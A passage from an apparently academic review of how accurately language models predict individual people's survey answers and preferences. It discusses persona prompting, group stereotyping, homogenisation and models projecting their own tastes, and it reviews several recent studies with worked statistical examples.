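These are only two attempts, and neither was very thorough. Toubia and colleagues trained their model lightly on 500 personas, and Peng and colleagues noticed that theirs had become worse at following instructions. Kolluri and colleagues made a larger attempt with their SocSci210 model. One version reached a de-meaned R² of 7.57% on the 170 experiments it had trained on, but only 0.73% on the other 40. GPT-4o-mini, with no such training, scored 1.50% and 1.77% on the same two sets. What the fine-tuned model learned about how people answered the training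 questions did not carry over to new ones.

### Experiments where the twins get the average right

Wang and colleagues measured individual accuracy to find out whether twins can reduce the number of people an experiment needs. They took 12 comparisons from classic psychology experiments in Twin-2K-500. In each, participants saw one of two versions of a task, and the effect is the difference in average answers between the versions. They correlated the twins' answers with people's answers among participants who saw the same version, so the twins get no credit for predicting that the two versions produce different answers.

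| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation within a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Myside bias | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

The effects are in standard deviations. Framing experiments test whether people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The twins reproduced the framing effect fairly well, but their answers barely predicted who would answer higher or lower than others who read the same wording. For proportion dominance, the twins got the direction of the effect wrong but had the highest correlation. The median correlation was 0.028, and only two of the 12 comparisons exceeded 0.10.

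Under ideal conditions, a set of twins reduces the variance of an estimate by a fraction equal to the square of this correlation. Even the 0.260 for proportion dominance would improve precision no more than recruiting about 7% more human participants. Wang and colleagues also simulated studies that had reached only about 90% of their planned size. When the planned sizes were those of the original experiments, the twins never made up for the missing 10%. When the planned size was only 128 participants, the twins' correlation appeared strong enough to make up for it in 17.8% of simulations for proportion dominance, 3.0% for myside bias, and at most 1% for any other task.

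They also tried a test that they expected to favour the models. In an earlier study by Moore-Berg and colleagues, 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans had rated how warmly they felt towards each party and how civilised they considered its members. They had also guessed how the other side would answer. Wang and colleagues had six models predict these ratings and calculated the correlations within each party:

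| Model | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.222 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.195 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.190 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.187 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.111 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 |

GPT-5.4 improves only slightly on the much older GPT-4.1-mini, and the newer Qwen model does slightly worse than its predecessor. The correlations are higher than in most classic experiments. Differences between Democrats and Republicans can't explain them, because the calculation compares people only with others in their own party, but other group differences, such as age or education, may.

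### Is the information missing, or does the model fail to use it?

A twin may predict someone badly because the persona doesn't contain the relevant information, or because the model can't work out what the information implies. Asking participants better questions would address the first problem, and using better models would address the second.

In Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery of people's responses to particular items varied widely with the kind of question. When participants said how much they supported each of ten policies, recovery was 13.4 percentage points, about a quarter of the stable part. When they estimated how much of the public supported the same policies, it was only 1.5 points. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, it was 0.4 points, less than a hundredth of the stable part. People's own earlier answers recovered 25.6 points on those 29 questions, so inconsistency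 in people's answers can't explain the model's failure.

The personas include people's party and ideology, which are directly relevant to their policy views. They are less relevant to the other 29 questions, 21 of which come from experiments that showed people different versions of a task. The personas may therefore lack the information needed to predict those answers. But a model's training data may also contain far more about how conservatives and liberals view policies than about how personality relates to answers in a psychology experiment. Ahn and colleagues accept that their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

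Better evidence comes from a ridge regression fitted to the survey records from which the personas came. This simple statistical model adds up weighted answers and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. It reached a de-meaned R² of 9.00% in the new studies and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language models.

The regression had a big advantage. In Twin-2K-500, it was fitted to data from up to about 1,600 other people, so it could use the measured relationship between, for example, their income or extraversion and their answers to the target question. The language model had to rely on what it had learned about such relationships in training. The comparison is therefore unfair, but it shows that the records contain more information about these answers than the language model extracted. In Twin-2K-500, the regression predicted about ten percentage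 points more of the stable variation than the language model did, and neither method predicted another 46 points. Some of the information needed to predict the rest may be absent from the records, and some may be there in a form that a simple regression can't detect.

Wang and colleagues argue that a lack of relevant facts probably doesn't fully explain the weak results in the classic experiments, because the correlations stayed modest even when the outcome was closely tied to party identity. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because everyone within a party shares the same party label, so the label can't help a model tell them apart. Information about how strongly someone dislikes the other side would help, but a standard list of demographic facts doesn't include it.

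The strongest evidence that more information about a person improves predictions comes from Park and colleagues' simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than any of the models above. It closed 67% of the accuracy gap between guessing the most common answer and using the person's own retest when given interview and survey answers, compared with 5% when given only demographics. But the added information was unusually close to the target questions, because many of the survey answers came from the same broad survey and the interviews stated some of the answers outright. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude Opus 5.5 would do equally well with the Twin-2K-500 records, on which Ahn and colleagues did not test it.

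A direct test could give a language model the same advantage as the regression by including in the prompt the records of several hundred other participants and their answers to the target question. If the model's score rose from 5% to around 15%, its main weakness would be a lack of information about how the facts in a persona relate to the question. If the score stayed near 5%, the model would be failing to use information that a simple regression can use.

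## Does telling a model a person's group improve its predictions of that person?

When given 14 demographic facts about each participant in the 19 new studies, GPT-4.1 achieved a de-meaned R² of only 2.19%. Such facts can improve a prediction only if the person's group differs from other people on the item and the model estimates that difference about right. Even then, adjusting for the group may make the prediction for a particular person less accurate.

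### A real group difference can mislead about a person

In the film table, knowing that A and B are young raises the prediction for film 1 from 8 to 9. This cuts the error for A, who gave it a 10, from 2 points to 1, but raises the error for B, who gave it an 8, from 0 to 1. Their average squared error still falls from 2 to 1, so their age is useful information overall.

When groups differ only slightly, predicting a group's average instead of the overall average makes the prediction worse for many of its members. For example, if a group's answers follow a bell curve and its average is above the overall average by a fifth of the standard deviation within the group, the group's average is closer to the answers of 54% of members and further from those of the other 46%.

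### How much do groups differ?

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) used regressions to estimate how much of the variation in people's answers depends on facts about them. It covered ten datasets in which people had judged texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. The facts were mostly demographic, although some datasets also included attitudes and habits. These facts explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in each dataset, and less than 10% in all but one.

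The variance in these figures includes differences between the texts. Removing those differences, as de-meaned R² does, raises the share to between about 1% and 15%. The share is about 4% for the offensiveness of Reddit comments, so a model that used the exact size of these effects would have a typical error only about 2% smaller than one that predicted each comment's average rating for everyone.

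Voting is very different, since personal facts explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012. These facts again included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. Hu and Collier had language models predict answers to 21 questions from the same election survey. The more variance the facts explained in a regression, the better the models predicted, and one of the best models captured about 81% of the variance the regression explained. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models' predictions often explained none.

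Adding a persona can also raise a model's score without giving it much information about the person. On one toxicity dataset, adding personal facts raised Llama-2-70b's R² from 0.17 to 0.40, although those facts explained only about 3% of the variance. Most of the gain must have come from better predictions of how people in general rate the texts. GPT-4 already predicted the ratings well without the facts, and adding them lowered its R² slightly, from 0.56 to 0.53.

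*Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned models on people's judgements of texts and found another misleading gain. Including demographic facts seemed to improve predictions, but mainly for raters with a unique combination of attributes. The models used that combination to identify raters whose judgements they had already seen, and what they learned did not carry over to new raters with similar attributes.

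### Do models estimate the differences correctly?

Suppose a group's average differs from the overall average by d, and the model shifts its prediction by m. If its prediction was right on average before the shift, then:

reduction in average squared error = d² − (d − m)² = m × (2d − m)

The shift helps if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the real difference. A model that exaggerates a difference by half still gets 75% of the possible benefit. If the group doesn't differ at all, any shift makes the predictions worse.

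In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared how ratings differ between groups of people with how models' ratings change when the models are told to answer as a member of a particular group. They used 971 people's ratings of comments, emails and tweets, and had 23 open-weight models rate the same texts with and without that instruction. The table shows some results for models trained as assistants, with ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

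| Rating and group | Real difference from average | Shift in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, White raters | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Black raters | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated the first two differences, predicted one for women that did not exist, barely picked up one in Black raters' views of politeness, and got the direction wrong for Asian raters.

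The models' offensiveness ratings matched those of Black raters less well after the shift. By the formula, the shift should still have helped, because it was less than twice the real difference. But the formula assumes that the model starts from the right average, and the assistant models' upward shifts on offensiveness generally took their ratings further from the human ones.

On politeness, the models' starting error had the opposite effect. They rated the emails 0.38 on average, while people rated them 0.58, so almost any upward shift improved the match. Only 5 of the 11 group descriptions shifted the ratings in the direction of the group's real difference. A researcher who only compared accuracy with and without the group label might conclude that the models understood these groups, when the label had mostly corrected ratings that were too low overall.

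*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also found that prompts describing a demographic group sometimes shifted predictions in the wrong direction. These prompts gave the most variable results of the prompting methods it tested, and often the worst. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that estimating a group's average is easier than simulating its individual members, which makes these failures discouraging.

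### Do the predictions make group members look alike?

A model that estimates every group average correctly may still make identical predictions for two members of the same group. One way to detect this is to calculate the spread ratio, the standard deviation of the predictions within a group divided by the standard deviation of the members' real answers.

Another method is to check whether predictions lie closer to the group's average than people's own answers do. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on 1,000 participants in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions, five from each of 11 subject areas. Each model answered once with no information about the person and once with a profile containing facts such as age, education, occupation and continent.

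Their alignment score is the correlation between a person's answers and the model's across the 55 questions, averaged over people. It doesn't subtract each question's average answer, so it mostly reflects general accuracy. It is also calculated from option numbers, and some questions have four options while others have ten, so a model can probably raise its score just by choosing higher numbers on the longer scales.

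Zhong and colleagues measured individual distinctiveness with the homogenisation rate, the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers are. They used the group's median answer to each question as the typical answer, and averaged the rate over six ways of grouping people, such as by age or education. As a human baseline, they replaced the model's answers with those of another member of the same group, which were closer to the typical answers than the person's own about 50% of the time.

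| Model | Alignment, no profile | Alignment, with profile | Homogenisation rate | Spread ratio within groups | Differences between groups, relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 1.04 | 1.77 |
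| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 0.57 | 1.46 |

The last three columns show results for answers with a profile. Profiles improved alignment for five of the seven models, and all five had homogenisation rates above the human baseline. When Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, the real labels gave significantly higher rates than the shuffled ones for these five models on all six attributes. They conclude that profiles improve alignment by moving predictions towards group prototypes, so the predictions reflect individual differences less.

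The models make people within a group look more alike than they are, but matching the human baseline is a poor goal for prediction. In the film table, predicting each rater's scores from the other member of their age group keeps the real spread and gives a mean absolute error of 1.33 points. Predicting each group's mean instead raises the homogenisation rate to 100% but lowers the error to 0.67 points. A model given only someone's group has no information about how that person differs from the rest of it, so any differences it adds between members will usually increase the error.

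Under Cronbach's rule, the best spread ratio equals the correlation between predictions and answers within the group. In the new studies with the Twin-2K-500 panel, predictions from demographic facts correlated at about 0.15 with people's deviations. If the correlation were similar here, most of these models' predictions would vary too much within a group. The correlation may well be higher here, though, because the World Values Survey covers very different countries.

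The homogenisation rate can also be low even when a model treats everyone as identical. A model that predicted 5 for every film and every rater would have a rate of 0%, because its predictions would be far from both groups' typical ratings. This may partly explain Llama-3.1-8B's rate of 28%, since its predictions varied only 58% as much within groups as people's answers did.

The evidence that homogenisation causes the gains in alignment is also weak. Llama-3.1-70B gained the most from profiles (0.269) but had the lowest homogenisation rate of the five models that improved. GPT-5.1 gained only 0.029 and had a homogenisation rate of 80.8%. Across all seven models, the correlation between alignment with a profile and homogenisation is 0.81, but it drops to 0.24 without Llama-3.1-8B.

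Zhong and colleagues then replaced each profile with a short conversation about careers or investments. The average homogenisation rate fell from 66% to 44%, which they interpret as better preservation of individuality. But alignment also fell for five of the seven models. GPT-5 had written the user's messages from the same demographic profile, so they contained no new facts about the real person. The models' answers moved away from the group's typical answers, but there is no evidence that the person's own answers also differed from the group's.

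When the comparison was repeated with 80 real conversations from PRISM, three of four models again moved significantly further from the typical answers. Real conversations can contain information about the individual, but this check measured only distance from the group, not whether the predictions matched the participants' own answers.

### Demographic facts or earlier opinions?

Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, compared group facts with evidence about the person. They used votes by 5,775 users of Debate.org, a former debating website, on statements such as "Euthanasia should be legal". The models predicted each user's most recent 20% of votes from demographic facts, the older votes, or both. Malone and colleagues removed older statements that were nearly identical to any statement whose vote the models had to predict.

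The table gives average macro F1 scores for nine open-weight models. Macro F1 gives equal weight to how well a model identifies agreement and disagreement, so a model can't score well by always predicting the more common answer. Random guessing scores about 50.

| Subject | No information | Demographics | Earlier opinions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
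| Economics | 49.0 | 57.0 | 55.8 | 58.2 |
| Science | 54.5 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Technology | 47.1 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Music | 50.4 | 48.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Entertainment | 50.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| All 23 subjects | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

Demographics improved predictions most on questions about religion, politics and economics, but the "demographics" included the user's political and religious ideology. If a profile describes someone as an atheist, correctly predicting that they disagree with "There is a god" is little evidence that knowing their age or sex helps.

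On the subjects closest to personal taste, demographics helped little or not at all, while a user's earlier opinions improved the scores by a few points. Even with those opinions, the scores were barely better than guessing, and the music score is based on only 144 votes. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and had an average of about 16 earlier opinions per user, many of which may have been unrelated to the test statement.

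### What if the model has to infer the group?

Most of these studies tell the model the person's group explicitly, but a chatbot may have only a name, writing style or voice to infer it from. Research on such cues mostly examines how they change a model's answers, not whether those answers match real people's preferences. It can still show whether results for stated groups are likely to hold when a model has only these cues.

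In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) had three models give medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled that the user was Black or White through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and also rewrote prompts in African American Vernacular English. For each cue, they compared the advice on each prompt with the advice on the same prompt without a cue.

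How the prompt signalled a person's racial group affected the advice more than which group it signalled. Changes in the advice correlated at about 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled different groups, but at only about 0.66 when different kinds of cue signalled the same group.

Part of the reason is that models often don't infer the group from an indirect cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify the user's race, it recognised Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement, but only 9.7% of the time from dialect, between 8.6% and 35.6% from names, and less than 2% from earlier conversations. A cue can still change a model's answers without revealing the group. OLMo2-7B never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial differences in its advice than in the other models' advice. It was probably responding to the wording itself.

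Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between cues in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They compared six cues in seven models on writing and advice tasks, and the results were highly correlated across cues overall. But the choice of cue could still change the conclusion about how a model treats different groups.

A model may recognise a speaker's group from their voice but not use that information. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept speech. In one task, a model heard a sentence and chose between a continuation that fitted a stereotype of the speaker's group and one that contradicted it. Qwen3-Omni correctly identified 88.1% of elderly speakers when asked their age group. It chose the stereotyped continuation 53.1% of the time when it only heard an elderly voice, but 85.3% when the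 prompt also stated the speaker's age.

Stating the group also improved performance on a task where the model was supposed to use that information. When asked to choose a product or health answer suited to the speaker's gender, the models were highly accurate if the prompt stated the gender, but did poorly for male speakers if they had only the voice. A test that states each rater's group may therefore overestimate both the useful and harmful effects of demographic information in a voice assistant.

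### How much weight should a person's group get?

If a researcher knows nothing about a person except their group, the group's true average is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error, even if it differs only slightly from the overall average. But a model's guess about the group may be a worse prediction than the overall average, as with Asian raters' views of politeness.

Once the researcher also has an earlier answer from the person, the best prediction usually lies between that answer and the group average:

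prediction = group average + w × (person's earlier answer − group average)

If the earlier answer was to the same question, its weight w is the retest reliability within the group. If that reliability is 0.61, as in the whole Twin-2K-500 panel, the group average gets a weight of 0.39. Averaging five earlier answers lowers the group average's weight to about 0.11. Answers to other questions are weaker evidence, so the group average should get more weight when the person has said nothing closely related to the target question.

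Group information makes a prediction worse if the model adds it to evidence that already reflects it. Suppose B has rated film 1 several times, always giving it an 8. Those ratings already include any effect of B's age, so adding another point because B is young would make the prediction less accurate. This may have happened in Malone and colleagues' study, where adding demographics to earlier opinions slightly lowered the scores for technology, sports and entertainment. But those differences are small enough to be chance, and the combination did best across all subjects.

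An adjustment that reduces the average error can still make predictions consistently worse for atypical members of a group, as it does for B. If the model misrepresents a group, predictions can also get worse for the group as a whole. In Occhipinti and colleagues' tests, telling assistant models to answer as a Black rater made their ratings less like those of Black raters, averaged over the three tasks, while telling them to answer as a White rater made their ratings slightly more like those of White raters.

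## Which parts of accuracy depend on the rater resembling the model?

A model might predict some people better than others because they share its tastes, meaning the answers it gives when asked for its own preferences. If those answers influence its predictions for other people, its accuracy for people who would answer the same way will overstate how well it can infer individual preferences.

No published study appears to have split a model's accuracy into general, stereotype and individual parts, then related each part to how closely the rater resembles the model. The nearest evidence comes from studies of choices between imagined lives, ratings of faces, and social norms in 90 societies, none of which was designed to answer this question.

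### When projection works

Projection, or predicting that others share one's own preferences, is a reasonable method for someone who knows little about other people. If each rater in the film table predicts that the other three will give the same scores as they did, the mean error is 1.56 points, compared with about 3.4 for random guessing. Projection does this well because nearly everyone likes film 1 and dislikes film 3, so anyone's scores are a rough guide to the item means.

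Each rater's scores also contain their own deviations, which don't help predict a stranger's scores. The item-mean baseline averages the other three raters, which cancels some of these deviations and lowers the error to 1.33. If a predictor already knows the item means, projection doesn't improve its predictions on average. It improves predictions for people who share the predictor's deviations but worsens them for everyone else.

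### The pull of the truth and the pull of one's own view

West and Kenny's truth and bias model (2011) comes from research on how people judge one another. It estimates how strongly a judgement follows the truth and how strongly it follows something else, such as the judge's own view. Applied to preference predictions, it amounts to:

prediction − item mean = c + t × (rater's answer − item mean) + p × (judge's own answer − item mean) + error

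The constant c is positive if the predictions are too high overall. The truth slope t measures how strongly the predictions follow the rater's deviations, and the projection slope p measures how strongly they follow the judge's own. A judge with t = 0 and p = 1 predicts their own answers for everyone.

In this model, bias can make a judge more accurate. A judge who projects their own views onto a similar person will often be right, which psychologists call indirect accuracy. The Social Accuracy Model has no term for the judge's own view, so researchers using it can mistake indirect accuracy for knowledge of the person.

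In the earlier example, a language model scores the three films 10, 4 and 1 itself and predicts the same scores for everyone. Subtracting the human item means of 8, 5 and 2 leaves predicted deviations of +2, −1 and −1. The table compares these with each rater's real deviations.

| Rater | Age group | Mean absolute error | Sum of products of predicted and real deviations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
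| A | young | 0 | +6 | 1.00 |
| B | young | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| C | older | 2 | −3 | −0.87 |
| D | older | 2 | −3 | −0.50 |

The model appears to predict the young raters much better, with an average error of 0.67 points compared with 2 for the older ones. Its predictions correlate perfectly with A's ratings, even though it has no information about A.

The products add up to zero across the four raters because each film's real deviations add up to zero, and multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change that. A de-meaned R² calculated over the whole table is therefore 0%, as it should be. The false impression arises only when a researcher compares raters or groups with each other.

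The truth and bias model corrects it. A regression that leaves out the AI model's own scores gives a truth slope of 0.75 among the young raters and −0.75 among the older raters. Including those scores gives a truth slope (t) of 0 and a projection slope (p) of 1 in both groups. The regression can't be run on A alone, because A's deviations are identical to the AI model's, which makes truth and projection indistinguishable.

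### Centring on the model's own averages

A simpler correction is to subtract the model's own item means, rather than the human ones, from its predictions. The model above predicts 10, 4 and 1 for everyone, so those are also its item means. Subtracting them leaves zero for every rater, and A's perfect correlation disappears.

The correction also works for a model whose predictions partly reflect raters' preferences but are biased towards its own taste. Suppose another model has the same taste, and each deviation it predicts is the average of the rater's real deviation and its own. Its item means are 9, 4.5 and 1.5.

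| Rater | Predictions | Mean absolute error | Correlation, human item means subtracted | Correlation, model's own item means subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 4, 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 9, 5, 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 8.5, 5, 1.5 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| D | 8.5, 4, 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

This model has the same amount of information about all four raters. Subtracting the human item means makes its predictions seem to track A's deviations perfectly and C's in reverse. Subtracting the model's own item means from its predictions instead shows that they track all four raters' deviations equally well. The errors in the third column are still real, and someone using the uncorrected predictions would serve A better than C. Correcting the model's item means would end A's advantage. Errors of 0.67 points for A and D and 0.33 for B and C would remain, because the model predicts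 only half of each rater's deviation.

Centring removes only what the model predicts for everyone, so it leaves selective projection, in which a judge assumes more similarity with some people than with others. A model could predict its own taste (10, 4, 1) for the young raters and the mirror image of that taste (6, 6, 3) for the older ones. Its item means would be exactly right, so centring would leave its de-meaned R² unchanged at 37.5%. That score reflects real information about how people differ, but only about whether each person is like or unlike the model. Predicting each age group's average reaches 50%.

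### Choosing between two lives

A model's own choices can predict people's choices well. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story spent several paragraphs on a person's work, family, hobbies and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. GPT-5.4 answered the same question about the same pairs, either immediately or after reasoning.

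The first two rows below show their results. The third row divides each correlation by the square roots of both sides' retest correlations to estimate how well the choices would agree without noise.

| | Another person | GPT-5.4, immediate | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Retest correlation of this predictor's own choices | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
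| Correlation with a person's choice, corrected for noise | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

GPT-5.4's choice predicts a person's choice better than another person's does, but much of this advantage comes from consistency. People asked about the same pair four weeks later chose the same life only 74% of the time. Correcting for noise leaves the model with a small lead, and the estimate of how well one person's choice predicts another's is too imprecise to be sure that any lead remains.

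Abdel Haq and colleagues explain the rest by how often the model sides with the majority. They assume that people choose at random part of the time and otherwise follow a stable preference. On that assumption, an average of 80% of people truly prefer the same life in a given pair. GPT-5.4 correctly infers the majority's preference for 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with reasoning, and guesses on the others. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from 100%.

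The same assumptions imply that GPT-5.4 without reasoning is much more accurate when the person agrees with the majority. It would match about 77% of a person's choices on pairs where the person truly prefers the more popular life, and about 23% on the others. The model's preferences are close to the majority's, so people who resemble the model mostly resemble the majority too.

This is general accuracy, even though the researchers never asked the model what most people would choose. A predictor that always picked the majority's true preference would correlate at about 0.41 with people's actual choices, only slightly higher than GPT-5.4 does. One that always picked each person's stable preference would reach about 0.70. Getting from 0.41 to 0.70 would take information about how people differ from the majority.

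Giving GPT-5.4 information about the person barely helped. Abdel Haq and colleagues told it the person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the person's answers to eight attitude questions on topics such as long life, money and risk.

| Information about the person | Correlation, immediate choice | Correlation, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.326 | 0.356 |
| Demographics | 0.330 | 0.360 |
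| Demographics and attitudes | 0.356 | 0.331 |

Many of the model's choices changed, so it did use the information, but the new choices didn't match the people's much better than the old ones had.

GPT-5.4's own preferences also differ from people's in ways that could make some people easier to predict. With reasoning, it valued extra years of life relative to income more than twice as highly as people did. If resemblance matters beyond agreement with the majority, the model should predict the preferences of people who especially want a long life more accurately. One of the eight attitude questions was about this, so the data would allow the comparison, but the paper doesn't report it.

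These choices also may not reflect the model's own taste. The prompt told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American, so it may have been imitating a typical American. If so, we would expect it to agree with the majority.

### Faces and the people who rate them

*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* comes closer to examining whether a model's ratings match some people's better than others'. It used 2,513 people's ratings of 102 photographed faces, and ratings of the same faces by Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models.

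| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.35 |
| One person and the average of the others | 0.59 |
| Claude, Gemini or GPT and one person | 0.43 to 0.46 |
| Claude, Gemini or GPT and the average person | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| Grok and one person | 0.33 |
| Grok and the average person | 0.58 |

Three of the four models agree with a person better than another person does, as in the life-story study and for a similar reason. A model that gives each face a single rating can agree with raters in general only through their shared taste, because its agreement with their individual deviations from that taste cancels out, as it did in the film table. Multiplying a typical model's correlation with the average rating (0.75) by a typical person's (0.59) gives 0.44, almost exactly the agreement between models and individuals. Multiplying 0.59 by itself gives 0.35, the agreement between two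 people.

The comparison also favours the models because each model score averages between 6 and 41 ratings of the same face, while each person rated a face once.

To see whether resemblance matters, we therefore have to compare groups of raters rather than average over all of them. The differences between groups were small. When the researchers pooled the four models' ratings and divided the raters by sex, age and sexual preference, the correlation was highest for women aged 17 to 22 attracted to both sexes (0.49) and lowest for men aged 23 to 30 attracted to men (0.40). The researchers didn't test these differences formally, and the group of men had only 40 people.

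In a separate regression, women's ratings followed those of all four models slightly more closely than men's did. But on a measure that also depends on how high the ratings are, men agreed with the models slightly more. The models gave the faces an average of 4.7 on a 7-point scale, while people gave them 3.0, so raters could score higher on that measure by giving higher ratings as well as by having similar taste.

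The paper suggests that the models may match women more closely because women distinguish less between male and female faces. People rated male faces 0.65 points lower than female faces, other things being equal, while the gap for the models was only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Raters with a smaller gap will therefore rank the faces more as the models do. They would still resemble the models, but in how much a face's sex affects their ratings rather than in overall taste.

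Another possibility is that some groups rated more consistently. Nobody rated a face twice, so the study can't rule this out. It also has no information on the raters' ethnicity or culture, where differences in resemblance might be larger. Qoves, the company behind the study, sells beauty advice, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

### Norms in 90 societies

The best evidence on different parts of accuracy concerns whole societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They rated the appropriateness of 150 scenarios, each combining a behaviour with a situation. Four models estimated each society's average rating of each scenario on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

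The models had smaller errors for more developed societies, even after the researchers removed each society's overall tendency to rate high or low. Much of what models learn comes from English-language text written in rich countries, so the errors seem to be smaller because these societies resemble the model.

But more developed societies in the survey also had more typical norms, closer to the average of the other societies, and their average ratings varied more between scenarios. Eriksson and colleagues put development, atypicality and this spread of ratings into one regression. The table shows how many standard deviations the error changes when each measure rises by one standard deviation.

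| Model | Development alone | Development, adjusted for the other two | Atypicality | Spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.75 | −0.14 | +0.22 | −0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.52 | +0.15 | +0.49 | −0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.66 | −0.05 | +0.51 | −0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.77 | −0.17 | +0.25 | −0.72 |

Most of the advantage for developed societies disappears, and for two of the models the remainder is indistinguishable from zero. The spread of ratings matters more than typicality in all four models. The models' estimates varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much between scenarios as the survey averages did, so a society with widely spread ratings uses the scale more like the models do. Adjusting for spread may therefore remove one kind of resemblance along with the confounding. Development and spread are also closely correlated (0.71), so the regression can't cleanly separate their effects.

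The supplement comes close to splitting accuracy into parts by measuring how well the models recover a society's deviations, meaning how much more or less acceptable than average that society finds each scenario. Eriksson and colleagues subtracted the models' own averages across societies from their estimates, which removes anything a model predicts for every society alike. A recovery of 1 would mean the estimated deviations are, on average, as large as the real ones. The figures below are averages over the four models.

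| Region | Mean error within a society | Recovery of the society's deviations |
|---|---|---|
| West | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Latin America | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Asia | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Africa | 0.86 | 0.25 |

The models' errors are smallest for Western societies, but recovery is highest for Asia in all four models. Their general estimate of norms fits the West best, but they are no more accurate for Western societies when estimating how a society differs from the rest of the world. A researcher who looked only at the errors would conclude that the models represent Western societies best.

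Recovery here is a slope, so a model can raise it by exaggerating real differences. The models' estimates of how societies differ were also weak everywhere. For a given scenario, they correlated with the real averages across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33. Because the study compares societies, its recovery figures correspond to stereotype accuracy and don't show whether a model more accurately predicts individuals who resemble it.

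Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the scenarios without naming a society, which gives something like a default taste. For three of the models, this default was closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was closest to the model's estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But when the defaults were compared with the norms people actually reported, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies. Being American or Western is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether someone's answers are like the model's.

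These results also offer some evidence against heavy projection. If a model started from its default and adjusted it only slightly for each society, its estimates should center near that default. But the defaults were 0.19 to 0.30 points from the models' average estimates, about as far as the typical society's estimate (0.19 to 0.23 points) or farther.

### A test that separates resemblance from everything else

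A proper test needs a panel of raters who answer many items and later answer some of them again. The researcher randomly splits the items into two sets, one for measuring resemblance and one for measuring accuracy.

The model answers the resemblance items as itself, without a persona. The researcher should ask each item several times and average the answers. For choices, the researcher should also vary the order of the options, because GPT-5.4, when answering immediately, favoured whichever life story came second about five times as strongly as people favoured whichever came first. Resemblance is the correlation between the rater's answers and the model's after subtracting the average human answer to each item from both. Without that subtraction, the correlation would mostly reflect how typical the rater is.

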